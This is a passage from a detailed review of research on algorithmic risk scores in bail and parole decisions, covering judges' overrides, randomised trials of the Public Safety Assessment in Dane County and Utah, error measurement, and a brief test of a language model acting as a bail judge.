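A score can also affect how judges apply their other aims. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested this in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2019), an experiment in which judges read a short description of an invented case and chose a sentence. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judge received risk assessment information.

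The same risk information made judges less likely to choose incarceration for the affluent defendant and more likely to choose it for the poor one. If the judges had used the information only to learn how risky the defendant was, it should have moved both decisions in the same direction.

The score may have changed why poverty mattered to judges. A judge thinking about blame may be lenient towards a poor defendant because he has had a harder life. Once a risk score directs her attention to future crime, she may start to see his lack of money or stable work as a danger sign. The score would then have changed her aims, or at least how much weight she gives each of them. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021) which similarly suggests that risk assessments may have made people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other considerations.

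But judges might also have read the same score differently because they expected different levels of risk from the two defendants. A judge who expected the affluent defendant to be riskier than the score suggested, and the poor one to be safer, could have lowered the first estimate and raised the second. The cases were also hypothetical, so the judges' decisions could not send anyone to prison or draw complaints from voters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a score's effect can depend on a defendant's class than of how much it does in real courtrooms.

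### How to tell the explanations apart

Court records show what a judge decided, but usually not why. Researchers could learn more by asking judges to estimate each defendant's risk as well as make a decision. If a judge sees a recommendation and switches from bail to release, but her risk estimate stays at 25%, the recommendation didn't change her decision by changing her prediction. Her estimate might not be honest, though, because a judge who wants to justify a release has a reason to report a low risk.

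Changing who can see the recommendation would help to show whether judges use it as cover. The experiment with freelance workers did this. A version for judges could use invented cases and tell some participants that colleagues would review their decisions alongside the recommendations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a judge who sees the recommendation herself.

| Main reason for her decision | Her estimate of the risk | If nobody else will see the recommendation |
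|---|---|---|
| She learns about risk from the recommendation | Changes | She still follows it |
| She wants protection from blame | Stays the same | She follows it less often |
| She would regret a mistake more after departing | Stays the same | She still follows it |
| She has an aim besides preventing misconduct | May match the score | She still departs from it |

Researchers could check whether judges in real courts follow recommendations more closely before a contested election or after a released defendant commits a widely reported crime. Albright notes that Angelova and colleagues found something related: judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame could explain this, but such an arrest might also make judges overestimate the next defendant's risk.

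To tell whether judges favour the young out of mercy or because of a mistaken belief about age and risk, researchers could give them accurate reoffending rates for each age group and see whether they still favour the young. They could also ask judges to sentence two people of different ages with the same stated risk. A judge who gives the younger person a lighter sentence is probably acting on something other than her prediction, unless she doesn't believe the stated risk.

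## Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

A judge may override an algorithm because she prefers a different release rate or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues separated these two reasons in their study of 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion and that 10% did better. They reported the 90% figure in a December 2022 draft, and both percentages in a September 2023 working paper and in the abstract of the study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The more detailed estimates, such as the size of the average effect, come from the working paper.

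### Comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate

For each judge, the researchers calculate

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates count only people released, and a positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. To find the algorithm's rate for a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 70% with the lowest scores. (Judges saw only a score from 1 to 6, but the researchers ranked defendants by the points behind the new-arrest score, which run from 0 to 30.)

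Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 900 | 700 |
| Misconduct among them | 126 (14%) | 84 (12%) |
| Misconduct if the algorithm chose the same number | 135 (15%) | 70 (10%) |
| Judge minus algorithm | −1 point | +2 points |

The strict judge has the lower misconduct rate only because she releases fewer people. If the algorithm had chosen the 700 people to release, the rate would have been lower still. The lenient judge has a higher misconduct rate, but she chose whom to release better than the algorithm would have. If a third judge agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release only half of all defendants, the difference between her misconduct rate and the algorithm's at the same number of releases would be zero, even though she overrode hundreds of its recommendations.

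The difference doesn't show whether a judge's result came from private information or from how she weighed the record.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

The algorithm's misconduct rate can't be observed directly because of selective labels, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges. The court runs day and night with a rotating staff, so a defendant's judge depended on when and where police arrested him. Within the same shift and period, lenient and strict judges were assigned defendants with similar ages, records and charges. If their released defendants behaved differently, it was probably because of the judges' decisions rather than the cases they got.

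In the invented example, the researchers would need to know how many of the 700 lowest-scoring defendants would commit misconduct if the court released them all. Suppose no judge did that, but some judges released 80% of these defendants, and 8.8% of those released committed misconduct. Other judges released 90%, and the rate was 9.4%. If the trend continues in a straight line, the rate would be 10% for a judge who released everyone, or 70 of the 700, as in the table.

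Angelova and colleagues repeated this at nine cut-offs on the real score. They estimate that 11.5% of the lowest-scoring 69% of defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 13.8% of everyone the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% of all defendants. They joined the nine estimates with straight lines to compare every judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

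The last step corrects for luck, because a judge with only a few hundred cases may have a high misconduct rate by chance. In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share rose to 90% after the researchers applied a correction that pulls noisy estimates towards the average. This estimate is for the whole group of judges. It implies that about six of the 62 judges did at least as well as the algorithm, but the researchers say that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

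### How much worse the decisions were

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), about 15% of the actual misconduct rate of 15.9%. A more flexible machine-learning model built from the same recorded facts would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than that model.

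The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a rule that releases people at random, which means that the people these judges detained were safer, on average, than the people they released.

The averages for the whole court also suggest that judges chose poorly whom to detain. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, would have lowered the court's misconduct rate. The total amount of misconduct would still have risen. But the estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so its difference from 15.9% could be due to chance, and this evidence is much weaker than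 the evidence that judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Reweighing the record or reacting to something else

To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers split the 62 judges into a "high-skill" group of 19 and a "low-skill" group of 43. The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. It is therefore larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, and some of its members may well have done worse.

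High-skill and low-skill judges used recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. When the score crossed the threshold at which the algorithm recommended detention, release rates fell by 16 percentage points among high-skill judges and 13 among low-skill judges, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both high-skill and low-skill judges also gave extra weight to facts already included in the score. Among defendants with the same new-arrest score and otherwise similar records, high-skill judges were 13 percentage points less likely to release those who were on parole or probation, and low-skill judges were 15 points less likely. This looks like double counting, although the judges might also have been correcting a rough formula.

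The researchers built a model of each group's usual decisions, like the "predicted judge" in the New York study. The table shows, in percentage points of misconduct, how much of the difference between the judges and the algorithm comes from the judges' usual way of weighing the record, including any double counting, and how much comes from departures from it in particular cases.

| | All judges | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
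|---|---|---|---|
| Judges minus algorithm | +2.4 | −1.5 | +3.5 |
| From the usual way of weighing the record | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| From departures in particular cases | +1.9 | −1.7 | +2.8 |

The judges' usual way of weighing the record added about half a point of misconduct, and with a standard error of about 0.6 it may have added none. Most of the added misconduct came from their departures from that usual weighing. Judges in this city did count recorded facts a second time, but that seems to be a minor reason why their overrides failed. The larger problem was that most of them responded to something outside the record, or to nothing consistent, and so overrode the algorithm for the wrong people.

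Angelova and colleagues found that high-skill judges did better than a model of their own decisions, while low-skill judges did worse. They take this as evidence that only the high-skill judges used private information well. The way they formed the groups partly guarantees this result. They sorted judges by their defendants' misconduct rates, so if the two groups' models perform about equally, the judges with low rates must beat their model and those with high rates must fall short of theirs. The models' similar performance is more informative, because it means the gap between the groups didn't come from how the judges used the record. Private information could explain the gap, but so could luck or the conditions that judges attached to release.

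### What the judges may have known

The researchers looked for private information in the written reports given to the judges. They recorded whether each defendant was homeless, had no telephone or lived out of state, whether the charge involved violence, and what the pretrial officer recommended.

Low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address and 10 points less likely to release someone whose telephone number was missing. For high-skill judges, the differences were 3 and 6 points. The researchers report that neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. Low-skill judges gave less weight than high-skill judges to violent charges involving an adult and to the officer's aggravating factors, both of which do predict misconduct.

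These differences are too small to explain much. When the researchers added all the private facts they had recorded to the model of the high-skill judges, the unexplained part of those judges' advantage fell only from 1.74 points to 1.67. So we still don't know what gave the better judges most of their advantage, even though the report contained nearly everything they knew when they decided. They may have noticed details that the researchers didn't record, such as the full description of the offence.

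The evidence on what misled the other judges is clearer. The researchers measured how judges' release decisions changed after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that defendant, and his arrest is almost no evidence about the next one. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points. A graph in NBER's summary of the study shows a drop of about 12 points in the second shift. High-skill judges' release rate didn't change, although the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

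Across all judges, release rates after such a case fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. If the judges had become better at spotting risky people, misconduct among released defendants should have fallen. It did not detectably fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of several points.

The researchers also surveyed the judges between May 2021 and January 2022, and 28 of the 62 rated how important 19 factors were in their decisions about whether to impose money bail. High-skill and low-skill judges gave similar ratings to recorded facts such as past convictions. High-skill judges rated mental health, drug use and financial resources higher, while low-skill judges gave higher ratings to demographic facts, mainly race. With so few judges, both differences are of borderline statistical significance. The judges may also not know, or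 not want to admit, what influences them.

### Conditions and cash

High-skill judges attached conditions to release more often than low-skill judges. For defendants with the same score, they were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail.

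Angelova and colleagues argue that judges need private information to choose a suitable release condition, since the algorithm doesn't show whether a defendant has a drug problem. But if supervision reduces misconduct for everyone, a judge could get a low misconduct rate by ordering it routinely, without private information about the defendants. She would then appear skilled when compared with the algorithm. A court would still want more judges like her, but it could get the same benefit by ordering more supervision and letting the algorithm choose whom to release.

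Money bail causes a different problem. A defendant who pays counts as released, so his ability to pay partly determines whether the case counts as an override. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention and the judge sets bail at $20,000, expecting the defendant to stay in jail. If his family finds the $2,000 deposit, the case counts as a lenient override. Of the people released despite the algorithm's recommendation to detain them, 82% had money bail.

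Some of the judges' poor results may therefore come from a system that releases people who have money, whether or not they are safe. Angelova and colleagues count predicting who can pay as part of a judge's skill. They also say that low-skill judges did particularly badly with money bail. Among defendants with similar scores who paid to get out, misconduct was 4.6 points higher for low-skill judges than for high-skill ones. The gap was 2.9 points among those released without money bail, and the difference between the two gaps isn't statistically significant.

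### How much depends on the extrapolation

The data alone put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0%, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, to 98%, if none would have, so they can't show that most judges did worse. The researchers get from this range to 90% by assuming that the trend across judges extends to a judge who releases everyone.

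The assumption could fail if lenient judges were also better at choosing whom to release. Their low misconduct rates would then pull down the end of the line, and the algorithm would look better than it was. This concern is reasonable because judges in this city who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates, as they would have if all judges detained the riskiest people first. The researchers explain this by differences in skill among judges, and they found high-skill judges at all levels of leniency. But they used the same extrapolation to identify high-skill judges, so this finding can't fully rule out the problem.

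They also tried a method that relies less on the trend. At each cut-off, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then considered the best and worst possible behaviour of the few people that judge detained. At the lower cut-offs, at least one judge generally released everyone, so little or no guesswork was needed. With this method, between 87% and 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

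The table shows how the results change with other choices.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Trend allowed to curve | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
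| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Defendants aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |
| Felony charges | 78% | 14% |
| Other charges | 81% | 80% |

In every version, including several not shown here, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The comparison with random release is much less stable, and even the main estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 points. One reason is probably that this comparison requires estimating the risk of all defendants, including the highest-scoring ones, whom judges often detained. At most release rates, the comparison with the algorithm requires this only for lower-scoring defendants, whom judges usually released.

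Among people charged with felonies, few judges in this study did worse than chance, although most still did worse than the algorithm. The study therefore does not show that most judges would do as well by deciding at random.

### Judges' aims and what an arrest measures

A judge with other aims could also look like a poor predictor. The law in this city allows her to consider only misconduct, but she might, without saying so, be more lenient toward people with young children.

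The researchers tested whether judges looked like bad predictors only because they were lenient towards certain groups. They compared judges with the algorithm among defendants of the same race, age range or level of education. A judge who was lenient towards the young but predicted well should do as well as the algorithm among young defendants, but most judges did worse in these comparisons. The researchers could check only one recorded trait at a time, however, so a judge who was lenient towards parents in every age group would still look like a bad predictor. They also considered whether judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

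A judge's standards may also change over time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. The judges soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct rates changed little. If a judge detains everyone above a 15% risk before an election and everyone above 30% afterwards, she will detain some people before it who are safer than people she releases after it. Across both periods, she will look worse than an algorithm with a fixed cut-off, even if she estimates every defendant's risk perfectly.

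The measure of misconduct has its own weakness, because it relies mostly on arrests. About 83% of the released defendants who committed misconduct had a new arrest, and the rest only missed court. Police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and they arrest some people who haven't committed one. The algorithm's designers chose facts that predicted recorded misconduct, so if police watch people with long records more closely, the algorithm will look more accurate partly because it predicts police attention. If a judge was better at predicting crime than arrests, this measure wouldn't show it.

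Missed court dates depend much less on the police than new arrests do. When the researchers counted only missed court dates, 76% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, even though the ranking came from a score meant to predict new arrests. Policing may have made the judges look somewhat worse than they were, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### Finding the better judges in advance

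If a court knew which judges improved on the algorithm, it could let them override it and restrict the others. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half to test whether a judge's performance lasts. For every point by which a judge did worse than the algorithm in the first half, she did about 0.7 points worse in the second, with a standard error of 0.27. This suggests that the differences between judges aren't just luck.

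But the first-half results explained only 8% of the variation in the second-half results, because both are so noisy. After correcting for the noise, the researchers estimate a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's early results and her true later performance. A court with good records could therefore learn something about its judges from a year or two of outcomes, but it would often be wrong about a particular judge.

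Other information about the judges is even less useful for identifying the skilled ones. Experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not significantly predict who was in the high-skill group. Neither did the number of overrides, so a court can't pick out good judges by how often they follow the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group. This was the only significant result among the eight characteristics, although the same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the gap between each judge's misconduct rate and the algorithm's.

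### Overrides in parole supervision

Overrides appear more successful in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, October 2023), a working paper on parole in Georgia. An economist at Claremont Graduate University wrote it with an official at the Georgia Department of Community Supervision, which supervises people on parole and supplied the data.

The agency's algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10, but a parole officer can choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation with stricter supervision for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941.

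Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the algorithm, 55% of those whose officers chose stricter supervision, and 63% of those whose officers chose lighter supervision. After accounting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides reduced the share arrested by 5 to 8 percentage points, and they find no detectable effect from lighter overrides. They conclude that officers can identify people who benefit from closer supervision, and can relax it for others without increasing crime.

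The reduction could instead reflect which people the officers chose. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit may be larger than their estimate. Compared with people whose officers followed the algorithm, these people had more past arrests for violence, but they were about a year older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes. Such people may be less likely to be arrested again under any level of supervision, even if their crimes would be more serious. Assamidanov and Powell say that the agency assigned officers to parolees at random, but the officers still chose which of their parolees to supervise more closely, and that choice wasn't random. Their main estimates compare people who got an override with people who didn't.

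Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the officers added information. Closer supervision might reduce arrests by 5 points for anyone who gets it, in which case officers who chose people at random would produce the same result. In the bail study, the researchers held the release rate fixed so that a judge couldn't look skilled just by detaining more people. The equivalent test in Georgia would hold the number of strict-supervision places fixed and check whether arrests fell more when officers filled those places than when the agency gave them to the people with the highest scores.

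## Randomised trials of giving judges the score

Georgia's parole officers chose whom to supervise more closely, so the effect of their choices is hard to measure. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran trials of the PSA that randomised whether the judge saw the score. A computer calculated the score for every eligible defendant, but the judge received it in only about half of the cases. The two sets of cases should otherwise be alike, so a difference in how well judges decided them is probably due to the score.

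A judge still makes every decision in such a trial, so no defendant's liberty depends on an untested algorithm alone. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the design a clever choice for that reason.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

The researchers define an error by what the defendant would do if the court released him without cash bail. Releasing him is an error if he would commit misconduct, and imposing cash bail is an error if he would not. The misclassification rate is the share of all decisions that are errors of either kind.

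Selective labels hide the needless bail orders. Suppose judges decide 1,000 similar cases with the score and 1,000 without it.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested | 200 | 180 |
| Released, not arrested | 550 | 570 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Nobody knows how many of the 250 people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble, so we can't calculate the misclassification rate for either group. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. If that number is 650, judges set needless bail for 100 people when they don't see the score and 80 when they do. If it is 700, they set needless bail for 150 and 130. Either way, the score prevents 20 needless bail orders and 20 mistaken releases, so total errors fall by 40.

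D’Amour rewrites the researchers' formula in terms of two things that courts can observe. If ℓ is how bad a needless bail order is compared with a mistaken release, then

change in total cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in mistaken releases − ℓ × change in the release rate

In the example, ℓ is 1 and the release rate doesn't change, so the total changes by 2 × (−20), or −40. When the release rate stays the same, only the number of mistaken releases matters, because for each one that judges avoid, they release someone who would have behaved well instead.

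The calculation assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. This could fail if a judge told a defendant that his score was high and the warning changed his behaviour, or if judges who saw the score ordered more check-ins for the people they released. The analysis of the Dane County trial covers only whether the judge required cash, not conditions such as check-ins.

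### What changed in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. According to the 2024 preprint, the analysis covers around 40% of the cases in the trial.

Judges' choices between cash bail and a signature bond matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they didn't see it and 75.5% when they did. The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The score seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it, since judges set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

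Slides from a 2025 talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* give the number of defendants with each decision and outcome. The table shows how errors changed when judges saw the PSA, calculated from these counts in percentage points of all cases.

| Change with the PSA | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken releases | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| Needless cash bail | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
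| Total errors | +0.8 | −1.7 | +2.0 |

(The totals may differ from the sums because of rounding. The preprint also gives lower overall rates of misconduct than the slides, for example 18% instead of 29% for missed court, so the table is only a guide to the size of the changes.)

The researchers' estimates, which adjust for defendants' characteristics, show no statistically significant change in errors. They call these estimates relatively precise, but a simple calculation from the counts gives a wide range for the effect on errors about new arrests, from an improvement of 9 points to a worsening of about 5. The trial could easily have missed an improvement of a few points, which a court might care about.

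The researchers also checked whether seeing the recommendation made judges better at overriding it. If it had, judges who saw the PSA should have correctly released more of the people for whom it recommended cash bail, but there was no clear change here either.

### The algorithm without the judge

Judges decided every case in the trial, but the researchers could calculate what the PSA would have recommended in each. In the 943 cases where judges didn't see the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendations 659 times, so those 659 cases can't affect a comparison between judges and the PSA.

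In another 195 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, so court records show how the defendants behaved. In the remaining 89, the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. The PSA performs best if all of them would have stayed out of trouble and worst if none would have.

With these cases alone, the researchers could only place the gap between the PSA's misclassification rate and the judges' within a range 19 percentage points wide (2 × 89 ÷ 943). They narrowed the range by also using the cases in which judges did see the PSA.

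A range can still settle the question. Only 36 people in this group received a signature bond and were then arrested for a violent offence. Suppose, in the PSA's favour, that all 36 were among the 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail. It would have been right about those 36 and wrong about the other 159, making 123 more errors than the judges. Even if it was also right about all 89 people it would have released, it would still have made 34 more errors.

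The researchers found that following the PSA would have produced significantly more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did, whether the outcome measured was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The difference was particularly large for non-white defendants. The rates of mistaken release generally did not differ significantly.

The evidence on total errors is more mixed. If needless bail and mistaken releases count equally, the PSA did significantly worse than the judges for new violent arrests. The judges did better on this outcome as long as needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent arrest. In the preprint's introduction, the researchers also claim that the PSA did significantly worse for missed court dates when the two errors count equally, but their detailed results support that only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a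 missed court date. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and never found clear evidence that the PSA was better.

They also looked for a rule about when to show judges the PSA. The best rule showed it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. They estimate that this rule would have cut the misclassification rate for new arrests by about 1 percentage point.

### A language model as judge

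The method works for any rule that produces a decision for each case, so the researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. They also told it to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime.

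Llama 3 recommended needless cash bail much more often than the judges did and made more errors in total. Mistaken releases generally didn't differ significantly between Llama 3 and the judges.

The test is weak evidence about what language models can do, because the researchers used one model and one set of instructions. The instructions also included no figures on how past defendants in Dane County had behaved. A model without information on how rarely defendants commit new violent crimes could easily set bail too often.

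### The full trial

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report on the whole Dane County trial after two years of follow-up. They describe the decision-makers as commissioners, the judicial officers who hold first hearings there. Whenever the commissioner saw the PSA, the prosecutor and defence lawyer did too, so the trial tested giving it to all three.

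Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. Most of the difference came from bail of $500 or less, which 30% received with the PSA and 19% without it.

Giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new offence in cases where judges received the PSA and 27% in cases where they did not.

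Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Or bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would commit misconduct after a signature bond but not after, say, a low cash bail. If the other 95% behave the same way under either decision, improving that decision could do little to reduce misconduct, even with a perfect risk score.

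Dane County stopped randomising without waiting for these results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that all eligible defendants in custody would get a PSA from 3 January 2020. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues said they were studying whether the same explanations held at their other trial sites and would report combined results later.

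### Harsher judges in Utah

Imai and colleagues analyse 9,855 first arrests from the trial in four Utah counties. The trial randomised by defendant, so judges saw the PSA either for all of a defendant's arrests or for none. It excluded people with records from other states that the software couldn't read. Utah judges decided from files without a hearing, so defendants couldn't know whether the judge had seen their scores.

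The table shows how often the PSA recommended release on own recognizance and how often judges granted it, calculated from the study's counts and percentages.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended own recognizance | 66% | 64% |
| Judge granted it, all cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge granted it when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Judge granted it when the PSA didn't | 15% | 16% |

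Releases rose mainly in cases where the PSA recommended release, which suggests that judges were responding to its assessment of each defendant. Even so, judges who saw a recommendation for release on own recognizance rejected it more than 70% of the time.

The PSA was harsher than the judges in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges in Utah, mostly because the judges differed. It recommended a signature bond in about 64% of the Dane County cases and own recognizance in a similar share of the Utah cases. Judges in Dane County granted a signature bond in about 75% of cases, while judges in Utah required no cash in only about 18% before they saw the PSA.

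The higher release rate did not clearly lead to more new arrests. Based on the published percentages, police arrested about 16% of defendants for a new offence within two years when judges didn't see the PSA and 17% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

By the Dane County measure, the PSA seems to have helped Utah's judges, but this doesn't show that they became better at telling defendants apart. Mistaken releases rose by about 0.8 percentage points of all cases, while correct releases rose by about 4.5 points, so needless bail fell by about 4.5 points. Total errors fell by nearly 4 points. About 16% of the additional people released were arrested again, a similar rate to defendants in general. If both kinds of error count equally, releasing anyone with a risk below 50% reduces expected errors, so releasing additional people at random would also have looked like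 an improvement.

Utah's judges may have known things the recommendation didn't capture. When the PSA recommended own recognizance and the judge didn't see the recommendation, police later arrested 9.8% of the people the judge released and 14.0% of those given cash bail. When the PSA recommended something stricter, the rates were 17.4% and 23.1%. The people given bail were arrested more often even though some of them presumably spent part of the two years in jail.

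The judges may have noticed something in the officer's affidavit or used details of the criminal record that a recommendation with only two options leaves out. Cash bail may also have changed how people behaved, for example if they lost a job because they were in jail. Imai and colleagues caution that these raw rates can't show how often the judges were right.

### What cash bail would change

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the court releases him without cash bail, but not what he will do if it sets bail. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have a 40% risk of arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the risk to 10% in the first group and leave it at 40% in the second. Both groups would get the same risk score, but bail would prevent 30 arrests in the first and none in the second.

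Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would take both possibilities into account. They sort defendants into four types.

| Their name for the type | If released | If given cash bail | What cash bail does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest | Nothing useful |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest | Prevents an arrest |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest | Causes an arrest |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest | Makes no difference |

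A triage score would give the probability that a defendant belongs to each type. A court would decide how bad it considers cash bail, a new arrest after release and a new arrest after bail, then choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. It could also add a penalty for regret. For example, it might count cash bail as worse for a safe person than for a preventable one, although neither would be arrested afterwards.

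Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because he experiences only one of the two decisions. Imai and colleagues therefore require the total loss to be the sum of a loss for what happened and a loss for what would have happened under the other decision. They then need to know only the risk under each decision for similar defendants, not each defendant's type.

To estimate those risks, the researchers assume that when two defendants' files contain the same relevant information, any difference in the judge's decisions is unrelated to how the defendants would behave. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, since the researchers had the files that judges saw. They used a language model to turn the affidavits into data they could adjust for. But the assumption would fail if a judge recognised a defendant from an earlier case and remembered something that wasn't in the file. The Dane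 County comparison of judges with and without the PSA doesn't need this assumption.

With these methods, whether the PSA improved Utah's decisions depends on how heavily the researchers penalise different outcomes. The more harm they assign to cash bail, the more often judges with the PSA make better decisions than judges without it, because they set cash bail less often. A small penalty for regret also favours the PSA, since it counts against needless bail. A larger penalty helps the PSA less, because in their set-up it also counts more heavily against releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

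A risk-score evaluation assigns cash bail the same cost whether or not the defendant is arrested afterwards. When Imai and colleagues let that cost depend on whether the defendant was arrested, the range of costs that favoured the PSA generally grew, though for new violent arrests it shrank if they left out regret. With the same assumed cost of bail, the best simple rule they could find sometimes used much less cash bail than the best rule under the risk-score approach.

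Their paper uses the idea only to evaluate decisions and doesn't provide a triage score that a court could adopt. A working score would need good estimates of how defendants respond to bail, and if only about 5% of people in a place like Dane County respond, those people could be hard to identify.

### Why the algorithm won in one study and lost in another

In Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides, an algorithm outperformed about 90% of judges. In Dane County, judges made fewer needless bail orders than they would have by following the PSA, and fewer total errors on at least one outcome. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

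Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, while the Dane County researchers compared judges with the PSA's actual recommendations. In cases where judges didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, and the judges set it for 25.2%. The Dane County comparison therefore tests two things at once, whether the PSA picked the right people and whether the county's policy recommended cash bail too often.

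An algorithm can be better than a judge at picking people and still do worse in this kind of comparison. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested if released.

| Who decides | Given cash bail | Needless bail | Mistaken releases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 165 | 215 | 380 |
| Algorithm, same number | 250 | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Algorithm, stricter policy | 350 | 220 | 170 | 390 |

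The algorithm ranks defendants in the same order in the last two rows. It makes fewer errors than the judge when both give cash bail to 250 people, but more when a stricter policy adds another 100. Of those 100, 30 would have been arrested and 70 would not, so adding them removes 30 errors and creates 70. If a mistaken release counted twice as much as a needless bail order, the stricter policy would do better than the judge, with a weighted error total of 560 against 595.

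Strictness affects error rates most when the outcome is rare. About 6% of the Dane County defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, so almost any bail order counts as needless when that is the only outcome. A rule that released everyone would almost certainly have made fewer errors than either the PSA or the judges. The PSA's poor result on this outcome is therefore good evidence against following its recommendations if violent arrests are the only concern and both kinds of error count equally, but it is weak evidence on whether judges rank defendants better.

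Dane County judges set cash bail at nearly the same rate with and without the PSA, so comparing those two groups avoids this problem. That comparison is the better evidence on whether the score helped judges choose the right people, and it showed no clear improvement.

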